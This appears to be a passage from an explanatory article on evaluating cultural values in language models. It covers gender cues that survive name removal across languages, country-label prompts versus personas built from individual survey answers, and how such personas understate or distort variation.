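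Grammar can leave similar clues. Feng and colleagues deleted names and words such as "girl" from stories, then tested whether software could still tell if the main character was female or male. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the deletions lowered the score for English stories from 0.999 to 0.634. The score for French stories fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, probably because French adjectives and participles still showed the character's gender. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that the French stories stereotype men and women more.

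A stricter test of values would be to remove the names, translate the whole reply into a common language, and check whether the advice has changed. A story about Mei in Beijing and one about Emily in Boston express the same priorities if both women defy their parents, take the job and end up happy.

### Country labels and personas built from survey answers

Liu and colleagues had models predict a country's answers from either the country's name alone or the name plus five examples of how people there had answered other questions. With English prompts, the examples raised the average alignment score for China from 0.836 to 0.860 but lowered it slightly for Germany, from 0.861 to 0.858. GPT-5's score barely rose for China and fell for Germany, perhaps because the model already had enough information about both countries. DeepSeek-V3's score for China rose much more, from 0.828 to 0.878.

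These examples still describe a country as a whole. A persona can instead describe one survey respondent. The researcher puts a respondent's answers to, say, thirty questions into the prompt and asks the model to predict that person's answer to another. The researcher repeats this for a thousand respondents and combines the predictions into a national result. Rozen and colleagues also simulated respondents who differed from one another, but picked the respondents' values from a list instead of taking them from real people.

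| | Country label | Persona from a respondent's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The country's name | Survey data on many individuals |
| Where the national result comes from | What the model has learned about the country | The mix of respondents, plus the model's predictions |
| Differences between people in the country | None, apart from chance | Those that the respondent's answers help to predict |
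| Main risk | Stereotypes | Errors that affect every prediction in the same way |

How much variation a persona preserves depends on how much its information explains. If the model gives its best guess for each person, then

spread of predictions = real spread × √(share of variation explained)

Suppose the answers of people in one country have a standard deviation of 2 points. If age, sex and education explain 10 per cent of the variation, predictions from these characteristics will have a standard deviation of about 0.63. If answers to thirty related questions explain 40 per cent, predictions from those answers will have a standard deviation of about 1.26. With only a country label, the best guess is the same for everyone in the country, so the standard deviation is zero. In all three cases, the average prediction could still match the national average.

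Asking a model for the probability of each answer, and then using those probabilities to draw an answer at random for each person, can restore the missing spread, but only if the probabilities are accurate. If the model gives the majority answer a probability of 95 per cent when the true figure is 60, the drawn answers will still leave out most of the minority.

Labels can understate differences between countries too. With English prompts and country labels, the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* varied, on average, almost as much between countries as people did (0.18 compared with 0.21). But they varied much less than people on homosexuality (0.29 compared with 0.59) and abortion (0.18 compared with 0.45).

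Personas made from survey answers carry over any bias in who took part, along with respondents' habits of agreeing or choosing extreme answers. They can also seem more accurate than they are if the prompt contains answers closely related to the one being predicted. Someone's view of divorce is easy to predict from her views on abortion and sex before marriage, but her opinion on a new technology is harder to predict. Averaging a thousand predictions doesn't remove an error they all share. A fair comparison with country labels would therefore use the same countries and questions for both methods, keep closely related answers out of the personas, and score the spread of the predictions as well as their average.
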